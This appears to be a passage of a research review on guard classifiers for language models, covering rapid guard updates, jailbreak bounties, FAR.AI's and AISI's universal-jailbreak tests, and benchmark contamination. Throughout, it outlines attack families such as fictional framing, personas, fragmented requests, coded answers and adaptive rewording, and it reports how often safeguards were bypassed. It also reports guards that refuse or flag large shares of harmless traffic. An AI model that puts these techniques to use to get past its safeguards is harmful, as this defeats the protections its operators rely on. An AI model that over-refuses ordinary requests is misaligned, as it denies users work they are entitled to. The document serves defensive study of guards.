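For either kind of failure, the staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new disguise, the models work out rules for rewriting text in that style and apply them to plain requests that people have already labelled. A harmless role-play request might ask the assistant to play a Roman fire chief directing an evacuation.

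For a new kind of harm, every harmless example closely resembles a harmful one. One harmful example tells people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas, and its harmless counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave. Another model checks each label against rules written for that threat.

SESG then selects the examples that the current guard finds hard. The guard judges each one eight times, and an example counts as hard if any verdict is wrong or if the average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds easy ones in proportion:

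easy examples kept for a label = ρ × hard examples with that label

The ratio ρ is 0.25 for the label that the guard handles worse and 0.5 for the other. In the gambling round, the original guard caught only 43% of harmful requests, so most of the hard examples were harmful. The reported totals imply 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones, to which SESG added 380 and 280 easy ones. The rule reduced the imbalance only slightly, leaving more than two-thirds of the final set harmful.

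Even so, the choice of easy examples affected false alarms. The table shows results for gambling, where all the harmless test items are about gambling or a closely related subject.

| Training examples | Number | Unsafe recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated examples | 4,000 | 96.9 | 2.0 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9 | 8.8 |
| Selected set with the two ratios swapped | 2,980 | 96.6 | 8.0 |
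| Selected set | 2,740 | 98.9 | 1.5 |

The guard trained on the selected set did slightly better than the one trained on the full set, by nine test items out of 756. On role-play, the two guards scored almost the same. Selection therefore helps mainly by making the training set smaller. This saves more time as threats accumulate, because each round trains a new guard from the base model on all the data kept so far.

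A fixed rule decides what happens to the new guard:

| Result after supervised training | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 on the new threat is below 90 | Generate new data |
| F1 is at least 95, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Correct with GRPO, then test again |

The GRPO stage uses all the accumulated data and penalises misses more than false alarms. If the guard still falls short, SESG generates new data, and if generation fails twice, people take over. Ming and colleagues compare these thresholds with the same scores they report as test results, so the tests may not have been fully independent of the decisions. With so few decisions, the effect on the scores is probably small.

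### How fast and how well the updates work

A round takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, five to generate data, three to check and select it, and six to train. GRPO adds another eight hours. Sangfor's earlier process, in which people labelled data and retrained the guard by hand, took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats without escalating them to people. A threat counts as closed when the guard passes the deployment tests, so some attacks of each kind can still get through.

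Ming and colleagues report six of these rounds in detail. Three dealt with disguises (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols) and three with new harms (false territorial claims, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling). F1 on each threat rose to at least 96 in the round that targeted it and stayed above 95 through the final round. Scores on six general safety benchmarks mostly rose, and any drops were small. The researchers repeated the sequence with three other base models of up to 8 billion parameters and saw the same pattern.

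An update can also reduce false alarms, as it did for role-play. The original guard caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests in the test but flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After the role-play round, it flagged 1.7% of the harmless requests. The 67% may overstate how often the guard raised false alarms in normal use, because the tests draw on real traffic that it had got wrong.

The researchers reproduced a published attack for each of the three disguises to check whether the guard had learned only the habits of Sangfor's own users. These test sets contain only harmful requests, so F1 overstates the share of attacks caught. On the mathematical attack, for example, the final F1 of 92.36 means the guard caught 429 of 500 requests, or 86%. The table gives F1 for Sangfor's own tests and, for the reproduced attacks, the share caught, calculated from the reported F1.

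| Disguise | F1, original guard | F1 just before its own round | F1 after its own round | Reproduced attacks caught before | Reproduced attacks caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (round 1) | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 60% | 89% |
| Role-play (round 5) | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 80% | 96% |
| Mathematical symbols (round 6) | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 63% | 86% |

Training on one version of a disguise clearly helped with another version of it, as Ming and colleagues conclude. They do not discuss how much training on one threat helped with different ones, but their results suggest that it helped very little. After five rounds of training on other threats, F1 on mathematical disguises had risen by less than 11 points, to 68.67. A guard that labelled every item in that test harmful would score 62.4. A round of training on mathematical disguises then added 28 points.

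Only two of those five rounds involved disguises, so this is a limited test of transfer between attack families. *DARWIN*'s guard, which trained on up to 200 disguises, improved much more on families it had not seen. Training on a variety of disguises may therefore help more against new attacks than training thoroughly on one at a time.

The GRPO stage may have reduced transfer to new threats. In the role-play round, it raised F1 on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44 and improved the scores on all four earlier threats. But on mathematical disguises, which the guard had not yet trained on, F1 fell from 73.19 to 68.67. The drop comes from a single training run and could be chance, but it would also be expected if this stage fitted the guard more closely to threats it had already trained on. The deployment rule could not detect such a loss, because it checks only the new threat and earlier ones.

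### Limits of responding afterwards

SESG failed to defend against only one threat, an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training language models). The models that write SESG's training data are weak in such languages, so the data was poor, and two attempts failed. AdaptiveGuard also learned attacks in Zulu more slowly than most other attacks. Attackers can choose from many such languages, and defending against attacks in each one may require people who speak it.

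SESG also depends on people to confirm every threat. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the system harder to poison. If unusual traffic could trigger an update automatically, an attacker might flood the guard with odd but harmless requests until it learned to block them.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates itself without human confirmation. The system uses a general language model to compare each request with stored jailbreaks and summaries of known techniques, and it updates this store instead of retraining. When its check on the answer catches a jailbreak that its check on the request missed, it stores the request. In a test that began with an empty store, the share of jailbreaks caught at the request stage rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 harmful prompts.

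The guard learned to detect attacks built on a fixed template almost perfectly from a few examples, but did much worse on PAIR and a similar method, which reword each request individually. It also can't learn from attacks that pass both checks. In a test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the first check missed 13.7%, and the second caught only about a sixth of those.

All these systems respond only after an attack has appeared, and often after it has worked. The 16 hours SESG needs do not include the time it takes to notice the threat. Suppose a new jailbreak gets 50 harmful answers a day, and the operator takes ten days to notice it and one day to update the guard. Users will have received 550 harmful answers before the update is finished. Halving the detection time would prevent 250 of them, compared with 25 for halving the update time.

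Peng and colleagues consider rapid updates most suitable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious damage. They warn that rapid updates alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause a disaster. They suggest rewarding people who report jailbreaks, so that operators hear of a new attack before someone uses it to cause harm.

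## What bug bounties and outside testers have found

Peng and colleagues suggested paying people who report jailbreaks, and several AI companies now offer bounties to outsiders who get forbidden answers out of their systems. Companies also let private testing firms and government institutes attack new models before release. Bounty participants and outside testers adapt their attacks to each defence, while most studies of guards use fixed prompts. These attackers have found universal jailbreaks even in systems that withstood every attack in a large automated test.

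The results come from tests of whole systems, where an attacker has to get past the assistant's own safety training as well as the guards. Anthropic's guards output scores without rationales. The defences of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models include a reasoning-based guard, so tests of those models are the most relevant to guards that reason.

### How a jailbreak bounty works

The organiser has to settle five things before the attacks begin:

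- the target, which is the assistant together with its guards and their settings
- the questions that a jailbreak has to get answered
- how detailed an answer must be to count
- what the testers may see, such as the guard's verdicts or a description of the system
- the reward, which usually rises with the number of questions answered

If the bounty were about stealing a tiger, the questions might cover the locks, the sedative and the lorry. A jailbreak that worked only on the lorry question would earn a small payment, and a single prompt that worked on every question would earn the full reward.

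A bounty in which nobody succeeds still provides some information. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on a system and find no universal jailbreak. If the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so the organiser can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this calculation treats all hours as equal, and an expert may find in a day what a hundred beginners would miss. The result also applies only to the questions asked and to people who consider the reward worth their time.

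### The bounty on Anthropic's prototype

Sharma and colleagues ran a private bounty on an early version of their guards through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. The bounty's ten questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They described the system's design to the testers and offered up to $15,000 per report.

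An answer passed if it earned at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's answer. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. A real attacker without scientific training would not get this feedback.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the system (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports. The programme paid out $95,000.

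If each hour of testing was equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, finding none in 4,720 hours suggests a rate below one per 1,600 hours. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it in that form.

The best reports mostly exploited the marking scheme. Some testers reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points by covering a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the scheme could not reliably separate ordinary knowledge from dangerous instructions, so some scores may have been too high and others too low.

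A software error let the assistant send up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged the answer, so one report at first looked like it contained a universal jailbreak. The researchers did not count this against the guards, but an attacker would still have received the text.

To see which part of the system did the work, the researchers replayed a random 10% of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defences:

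| Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Assistant's safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and request guard | 2% |
| Safety training, request guard and answer guard | 0.5% |

The guards provided nearly all of the protection. The rate without any defence is probably low because testers changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the marking scheme required.

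Sharma and colleagues also estimated how far partial success would get someone attempting a long project. They took the best tester's result, six questions out of ten, as a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer to every one is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. This probably overstates the protection, because a real attacker could retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere. The researchers present the model as an illustration and do not claim its figures are precise.

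After the bounty, Anthropic rebuilt the guards to block fewer harmless requests, then opened a public demonstration in February 2025. One participant broke it with a universal jailbreak.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues continued the bounty programme on four later systems. The first kept the prototype's pair of guards, which testers beat with fragmented requests and coded answers. The second used the single guard that reads the answer together with the request.

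This guard cost about 50% more to run than the pair, so the third system put the screening classifier in front of it. The fourth system replaced that classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the assistant's own internal state. As the assistant processes each token t, its layers produce long lists of numbers. The probe joins them into one list, ψ_t, and calculates

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

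where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high z_t means that the exchange looks harmful. The assistant has to produce ψ_t anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

Like the earlier answer guard, the probe learns from one label per exchange, so ordinary training would penalise it for correctly giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer. The researchers first average the scores over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd token from causing an alarm. With z̄_t for the averaged score, they then minimise

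L = sum over t of a_t × B(y, z̄_t)

a_t = exp(z̄_t) / sum over s of exp(z̄_s)

- B is −ln of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label y.
- a_t is the weight of token t, which is largest where the probe is most confident of harm.

Suppose the averaged scores at three points are −3, −2 and 4 (invented numbers). The weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.03, because the low scores at the start get very little weight. If it is harmless, the loss is 4.0, because nearly all the weight falls on the score of 4, which is a false alarm.

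In use, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which Anthropic had built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than a second classifier's scores did, so the probe and the classifier could each catch some attacks that the other missed. The fourth system needed 3.5% as much computing power as the original pair of guards.

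The table shows what bounty participants found. A high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and a universal one got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of which universal | High-risk per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.87 |
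| Single guard | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Single guard with a screening classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |

The last system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Its low rate of high-risk jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a single success. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The test conditions also differed between systems. For the last two, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. The guards also protected different assistants.

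Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks in the third system in more than half a million attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The count of zero for the fourth system, after about a third as many attempts, therefore doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

Testers who found universal jailbreaks in the first system reported spending 27 hours on average, and the one universal jailbreak found in the second system took 100 hours. Both figures leave out testers who searched and found nothing, so they don't show how long a typical attacker would need.

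A successful jailbreak can also make the assistant less capable. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that hide both the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49.0% with the other. A weapons project based on such answers would contain many errors. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less.

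### A test built from public techniques

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested how far an attacker could get by recombining known methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. Some are ways to present the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, change the form of the text, or follow up on the first answer. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million valid ways.

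The researchers tested 1,500 combinations on each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500. The harmful goals came from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers ran the full set in a domain only on combinations that had first passed two small tests in that domain.

| Stage | Goals in the domain | Successes needed |
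|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 72 | 54 |

A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed the last stage in at least one domain. This standard is looser than requiring an answer to every question, but it covers nine times as many questions in each domain as Anthropic's later bounties used in total.

The tests took place in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026. The cost estimates are for random search. The estimates for the last two models come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

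| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The researchers found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored them to any one model. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, since the two approaches nearly always did well in the same domains.

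The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a person blocked by one company's safeguards can take the same request to another company's model.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Three automated judges decided whether each attack had worked, and the researchers checked the judges against human labels on 600 answers. The judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If those rates applied to every combination, one that really worked on 90% of the goals would have a measured success rate of

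0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023 = 0.69

and would fall short of the 75% needed. The judges did better on some domains, missing only 11.4% of successes in cyber, so the effect varies. It probably hides few universal jailbreaks in the Claude and GPT models, because attacks on their predecessors rarely succeeded at all in preliminary tests.

None of the 1,000 random combinations worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so, by a calculation similar to the one for bounties, the share that works is probably below 0.3%. A collection of 100 million combinations could still contain up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. But the result does show that an attacker who tries public techniques roughly at random will usually fail.

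The researchers left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, because searching separately against every model and goal would have taken too many resources. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended systems. They therefore call their test a minimum standard. A model that fails it is easy to break, but one that passes may still be vulnerable.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. The explanation is plausible, but the test could not separate the effect of the layers from other causes, because the researchers attacked each system as a whole and never switched its guards off. FAR.AI also reports in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating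 Critical Research* (2025) that early layered defences were not enough. It found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5, including some involving weapons of mass destruction, and worked with both companies to reduce the risks.

### The reasoning guard in GPT-5.6

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model on July 9. AISI lists no post of its own on these tests, so the public description comes from OpenAI.

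OpenAI trains Sol to refuse dangerous requests. While Sol writes, classifiers similar to Anthropic's probe monitor its internal state and can pause the answer for a further check. Other classifiers scan each conversation for biological, chemical and cyber topics and pass relevant content to a reasoning-based guard similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

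On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of biology violations and 80.6% of cybersecurity violations. The two sets may not be equally hard, but a gap would be unsurprising because the guard has to assess the scale and purpose of security work as well as its subject. OpenAI allows a good deal of this work, such as human-led searches for flaws in code, but forbids using the same skills in large automated attacks.

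AISI tested the system in several rounds, and OpenAI improved it after each one. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking skill.

AISI's testers had far more information than an ordinary attacker. As they worked, they could read the reasoning guard's rationales, the exact wording of the policy, and the verdict on each attempt. In Man and colleagues' tests, explaining refusals helped attackers. A full rationale could help more, since it shows which arguments the guard accepted and which it rejected. No one has published the same test without this access, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

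By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Four private testing organisations had also attacked the system, starting on June 3, with the same view of the guard's reasoning as AISI had. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how many hours they spent testing.

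OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and measured the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. Without blocking, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak at first, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI already knew the attack when it made those repairs, so the result does not establish how the system handles other attacks.

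### How both results can be true

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month that OpenAI reported AISI's successes. The two groups ran very different tests.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fixed combinations of known techniques | New jailbreaks in each round |
| View of the guard | The assistant's answers only | Rationales, policy wording and verdicts |
| Tasks | Questions, some with scripted follow-ups | Cyber tasks, including long ones with many steps |
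| Time | Week of July 13 | Rounds before the release on July 9 |

The choice of attacks probably matters most. A fixed combination of attacks is tried once on each goal, while an expert can change a failed attempt and try again. Sol may also have done better because FAR.AI tested it after OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks AISI found.

Test results also differed for the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks with many turns. Patches between the two tests are therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference.

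The tests give a rough idea of whom the safeguards stop. Someone who copies techniques from the internet will probably fail against Sol but will often succeed against Grok 4.5. A skilled team that studies the system can still break Sol, at least for cyber tasks and with inside information. There is little evidence about capable attackers who lack that information. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's last bounty, where no one found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. Testers there had no access to rationales because the guards wrote none, but the bounty concerned weapons questions on a different system.

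Automation may let such attackers do more of what the experts can. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues class it among the adaptive attacks they left out. The method searches by querying the live system, so a company might notice the unusual traffic and close the account before the search ends. OpenAI already reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors. OpenAI's and AISI's testers had permission to keep trying, but a criminal would have to replace banned accounts or work more slowly.

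Xander Davies reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that testers broke every system they examined, but the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A model's general ability explained less than 10% of the differences in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably safer. Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user but a minor one for an organised group, especially if its members can share the finished jailbreak.

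### What the public record leaves out

Companies and testers publish only part of what they find. Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has reported jailbreaks, gives some of the reasons in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*: researchers often have to sign agreements that prevent them from publishing, and each company has its own way of receiving reports. Searching for harmful answers can also break a company's terms of use. The legal protection that companies offer to people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply, because many of the programmes that offer it exclude jailbreaks.

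OpenAI has run private bounties for jailbreaks that concern biological risks, while its public Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 excludes jailbreaks. A private bounty keeps dangerous answers among people the company has vetted. It also lets the company decide whether to disclose how many testers took part, how long they worked and how many succeeded. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare one system with another.

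Secrecy also makes some claims impossible to check. An AI-written news summary, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have security flaws similar to Anthropic's Fable model* (2026), links US export controls on Claude Fable 5 to weaknesses in its safeguards. If this is true, someone broke Fable even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, much as AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol. But an AI-written summary is weak evidence of why the government imposed the controls, and it does not establish that Fable's safeguards had failed.

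## How to test a guard on attacks it has not seen

Few developers can pay experts to attack every new version of a guard for thousands of hours. Most instead test the guard on prompts they kept out of training and report how it handles "unseen" attacks. These may be familiar jailbreaks with new questions in them or disguises that no one has tried before, and a guard that stops the first kind may do badly against the second.

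### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose a guard has trained on film scripts that hide a request for a way to steal a tiger. Developers could test it in four ways:

| Test | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| New request, known disguise | A film script that hides a request for a forged zookeeper's pass | The guard has not just memorised particular requests |
| New variant of a known family | The tiger request in a stage play | Small changes to the disguise do not defeat the guard |
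| New family | The tiger request in a code that is missing from the training data | Some of what the guard learned carries over to other kinds of disguise |
| Attacker that adapts to this guard | Someone who rewords the request after every refusal | This attacker failed within its budget |

A guard can pass the first test by flagging every film script, the second by flagging all fiction, and the third by flagging anything unusual. Each test therefore also needs harmless prompts written in the same forms as the attacks.

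Developers decide how to group attacks into families, and someone could count the stage play as a new family. A family may also be absent from the guard's safety training but present in its base model's training data, which outsiders usually cannot check.

Guards have so far tended to do worse as attacks become more novel. Peng and colleagues' guard stopped most variants of known attacks, but more than a quarter of the attacks from *DARWIN*'s held-out families still worked, and SESG's training on other threats barely helped with mathematical disguises. An adaptive attacker doesn't need a new family of attacks if rewording an old disguise is enough. FAR.AI's catalogue is very large but fixed, so it cannot replace this fourth test, which uses an adaptive attacker.

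### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. About half of the new prompts present a questionable request as business or research. Each guard judged each prompt once, and Young scored only the verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether writing a rationale helps a guard judge new prompts.

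The table gives accuracy in percent for the nine guards with separate results. The last column uses Young's totals to estimate the fall in accuracy on harmful prompts alone. The estimate is a range because the totals do not show how each guard did on the few harmless new prompts. A negative number means the guard caught a larger share of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones.

| Guard | Public | New | Fall (points) | Fall, harmful prompts only |
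|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 47 |
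| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

The fall in accuracy is misleading for some guards because the public and new sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, but only ten of the new ones are. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, so its 26-point fall comes almost entirely from this difference. Qwen3Guard's accuracy also fell on the harmful prompts alone, where it caught about 90% of the public ones and roughly a third of the new ones.

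A small drop in accuracy from public prompts to new ones is not enough to show that a guard is good, because a guard that guessed at random would show no drop at all. Young recommends judging guards mainly by this measure. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, but it handled only 66% of harmless prompts correctly. It was barely more accurate on the new prompts than its successor, which was far more accurate on the public ones.

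Some of the new "harmful" prompts are also very mild. In one, a customer whose grandmother has died asks for an exception to a shop's return policy. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and judging by the error rates, nearly all the prompts in its category count as harmful. A guard that lets these through may be applying its own policy correctly. The fall therefore reflects unfamiliar framing, milder harm and possibly leaked benchmark prompts. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove leakage, and that an author who writes the attacks may favour styles they expect to work.

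Nemotron answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. Users normally don't see a guard's output, so the practical danger depends on what the operator's software does with output it can't parse as a verdict. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on which of seven prompt templates it was given, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one point.

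Holding a whole dataset out of training takes less work than writing new prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this test to classifiers of malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. The researchers merged two datasets built on the same password game, because holding out only one would have left similar examples in the training data. They then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

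Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless examples. If developers split such data at random into training and test sets, a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that random splits overstated the classifiers' AUC by up to 8.4 points. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

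Neves and colleagues also tested their own small label-only guard on unfamiliar prompts. An early version had an F1 of 0.87 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the test. On 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, half of them harmless, its F1 was 0.67, the same score a guard would get by labelling every prompt unsafe.

### How benchmark prompts get into training data

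Guard developers draw on the same few public collections for training and testing. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) searched its guard's training data for benchmark prompts after training. It found overlap for 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts from Aegis 2.0, and 176 matched word for word. The training data drew on the repository behind Aegis 2.0 and included disguised versions of some of its entries. The request behind a test prompt may therefore have been in the guard's training data even when the wording differs.

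A test can fail to be independent of a guard's training even if developers don't copy any test prompts. The same developers warn that WildGuard's test set is not an independent check on their guard, because they trained on other examples from that collection. The warning also applies to GuardReasoner and other guards trained on WildGuard's data. Language models that write synthetic examples may reproduce published attacks, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their 50 prompts. Developers who pick the version with the best benchmark score also fit their guard to the benchmark, even if no test prompt enters the training data.

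The simplest check is to look for word sequences that the training data and the benchmark share. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports the share of a benchmark's n-word sequences that also occur in the training data, for n from 1 to 13. Short sequences overlapped because they consist of common words, but the overlap was zero at ten words. This rules out verbatim copying of long passages but not rewriting, since a film script that hides the tiger request may not share ten consecutive words with the plain version.

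Embeddings can catch some paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for AI agents, compared each test instruction with its nearest training example and found a similarity below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of them. Some software tools in the benchmarks closely resembled tools in the training data, so the paper also tested the guard after retraining it without the examples containing those tools. The guard's scores did not fall systematically. This test is more convincing than a similarity score because it measures whether the overlap had raised the scores.

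Reserving the test material first, as *AdaGuard* did with its held-out policies, avoids much of this work. A public benchmark can also stop being useful because it has leaked or is too easy. *AdaGuard* reports that on HarmBench, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 100 in two of its three reasoning settings, and a general Gemma 4 model scored 99.8 without any guard training.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

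The clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive tests concerns assistants that reason, not guards. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five assistants to treat a disguised request x′ like its plain version x. Their main method minimises

L = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

- h is the internal state of the assistant in training.
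- h₀ is the internal state of a frozen copy.
- The shared tokens are the last few before the assistant starts to write, typically about six, which are the same for both prompts.

They compared this activation training with output training, which teaches the assistant to respond to the disguised request with the same reasoning and answer it originally gave to the plain one.

The fixed test used jailbreaks written in advance. For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacker with GRPO against each version of each assistant. The attacker could read the assistant's responses and try again. A goal counted as reached if any of 40 attempts succeeded. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the fixed result first and the adaptive result second.

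| Assistant | No defence | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 94 | 0.0 / 1 | 4.5 / 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 100 | 18.4 / 30 | 0.0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 100 | 51.0 / 36 | 2.4 / 14 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 / 88 | 14.3 / 57 | 11.2 / 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 97 | 0.0 / 15.3 | 1.0 / 0 |

The fixed test alone might make undefended GPT-OSS-20B look fairly safe. But the jump from 12.2% on that test to 94% under the adaptive attack doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone, because the adaptive attacker also had many more attempts.

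In three cases the adaptive attacker did worse than the fixed prompts, although sampling error could explain much of this. Each attacker trained on only 15 goals, and GRPO learns little from an assistant that refuses nearly everything. An adaptive test can therefore be weak, so testers should run fixed attacks alongside it.

The choice of test can also change which defence looks better. Shah and colleagues trained the same assistants against prompt injection and tested them on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary tasks with planted instructions. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections succeeded 27.6% of the time after output training and 39.3% after activation training. When an adaptive attacker had eight attempts per task, the order reversed, with success rates of 57.4% after output training and 37.0% after activation training.

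Gemma's results on the same tasks show that extra attempts explain only part of the adaptive attacker's higher success rate. After activation training, fixed injections succeeded 2.0% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on at least 96% of tasks. Eight attempts at a 2% success rate would succeed on at most 15% of tasks, so most of the difference must come from better attacks.

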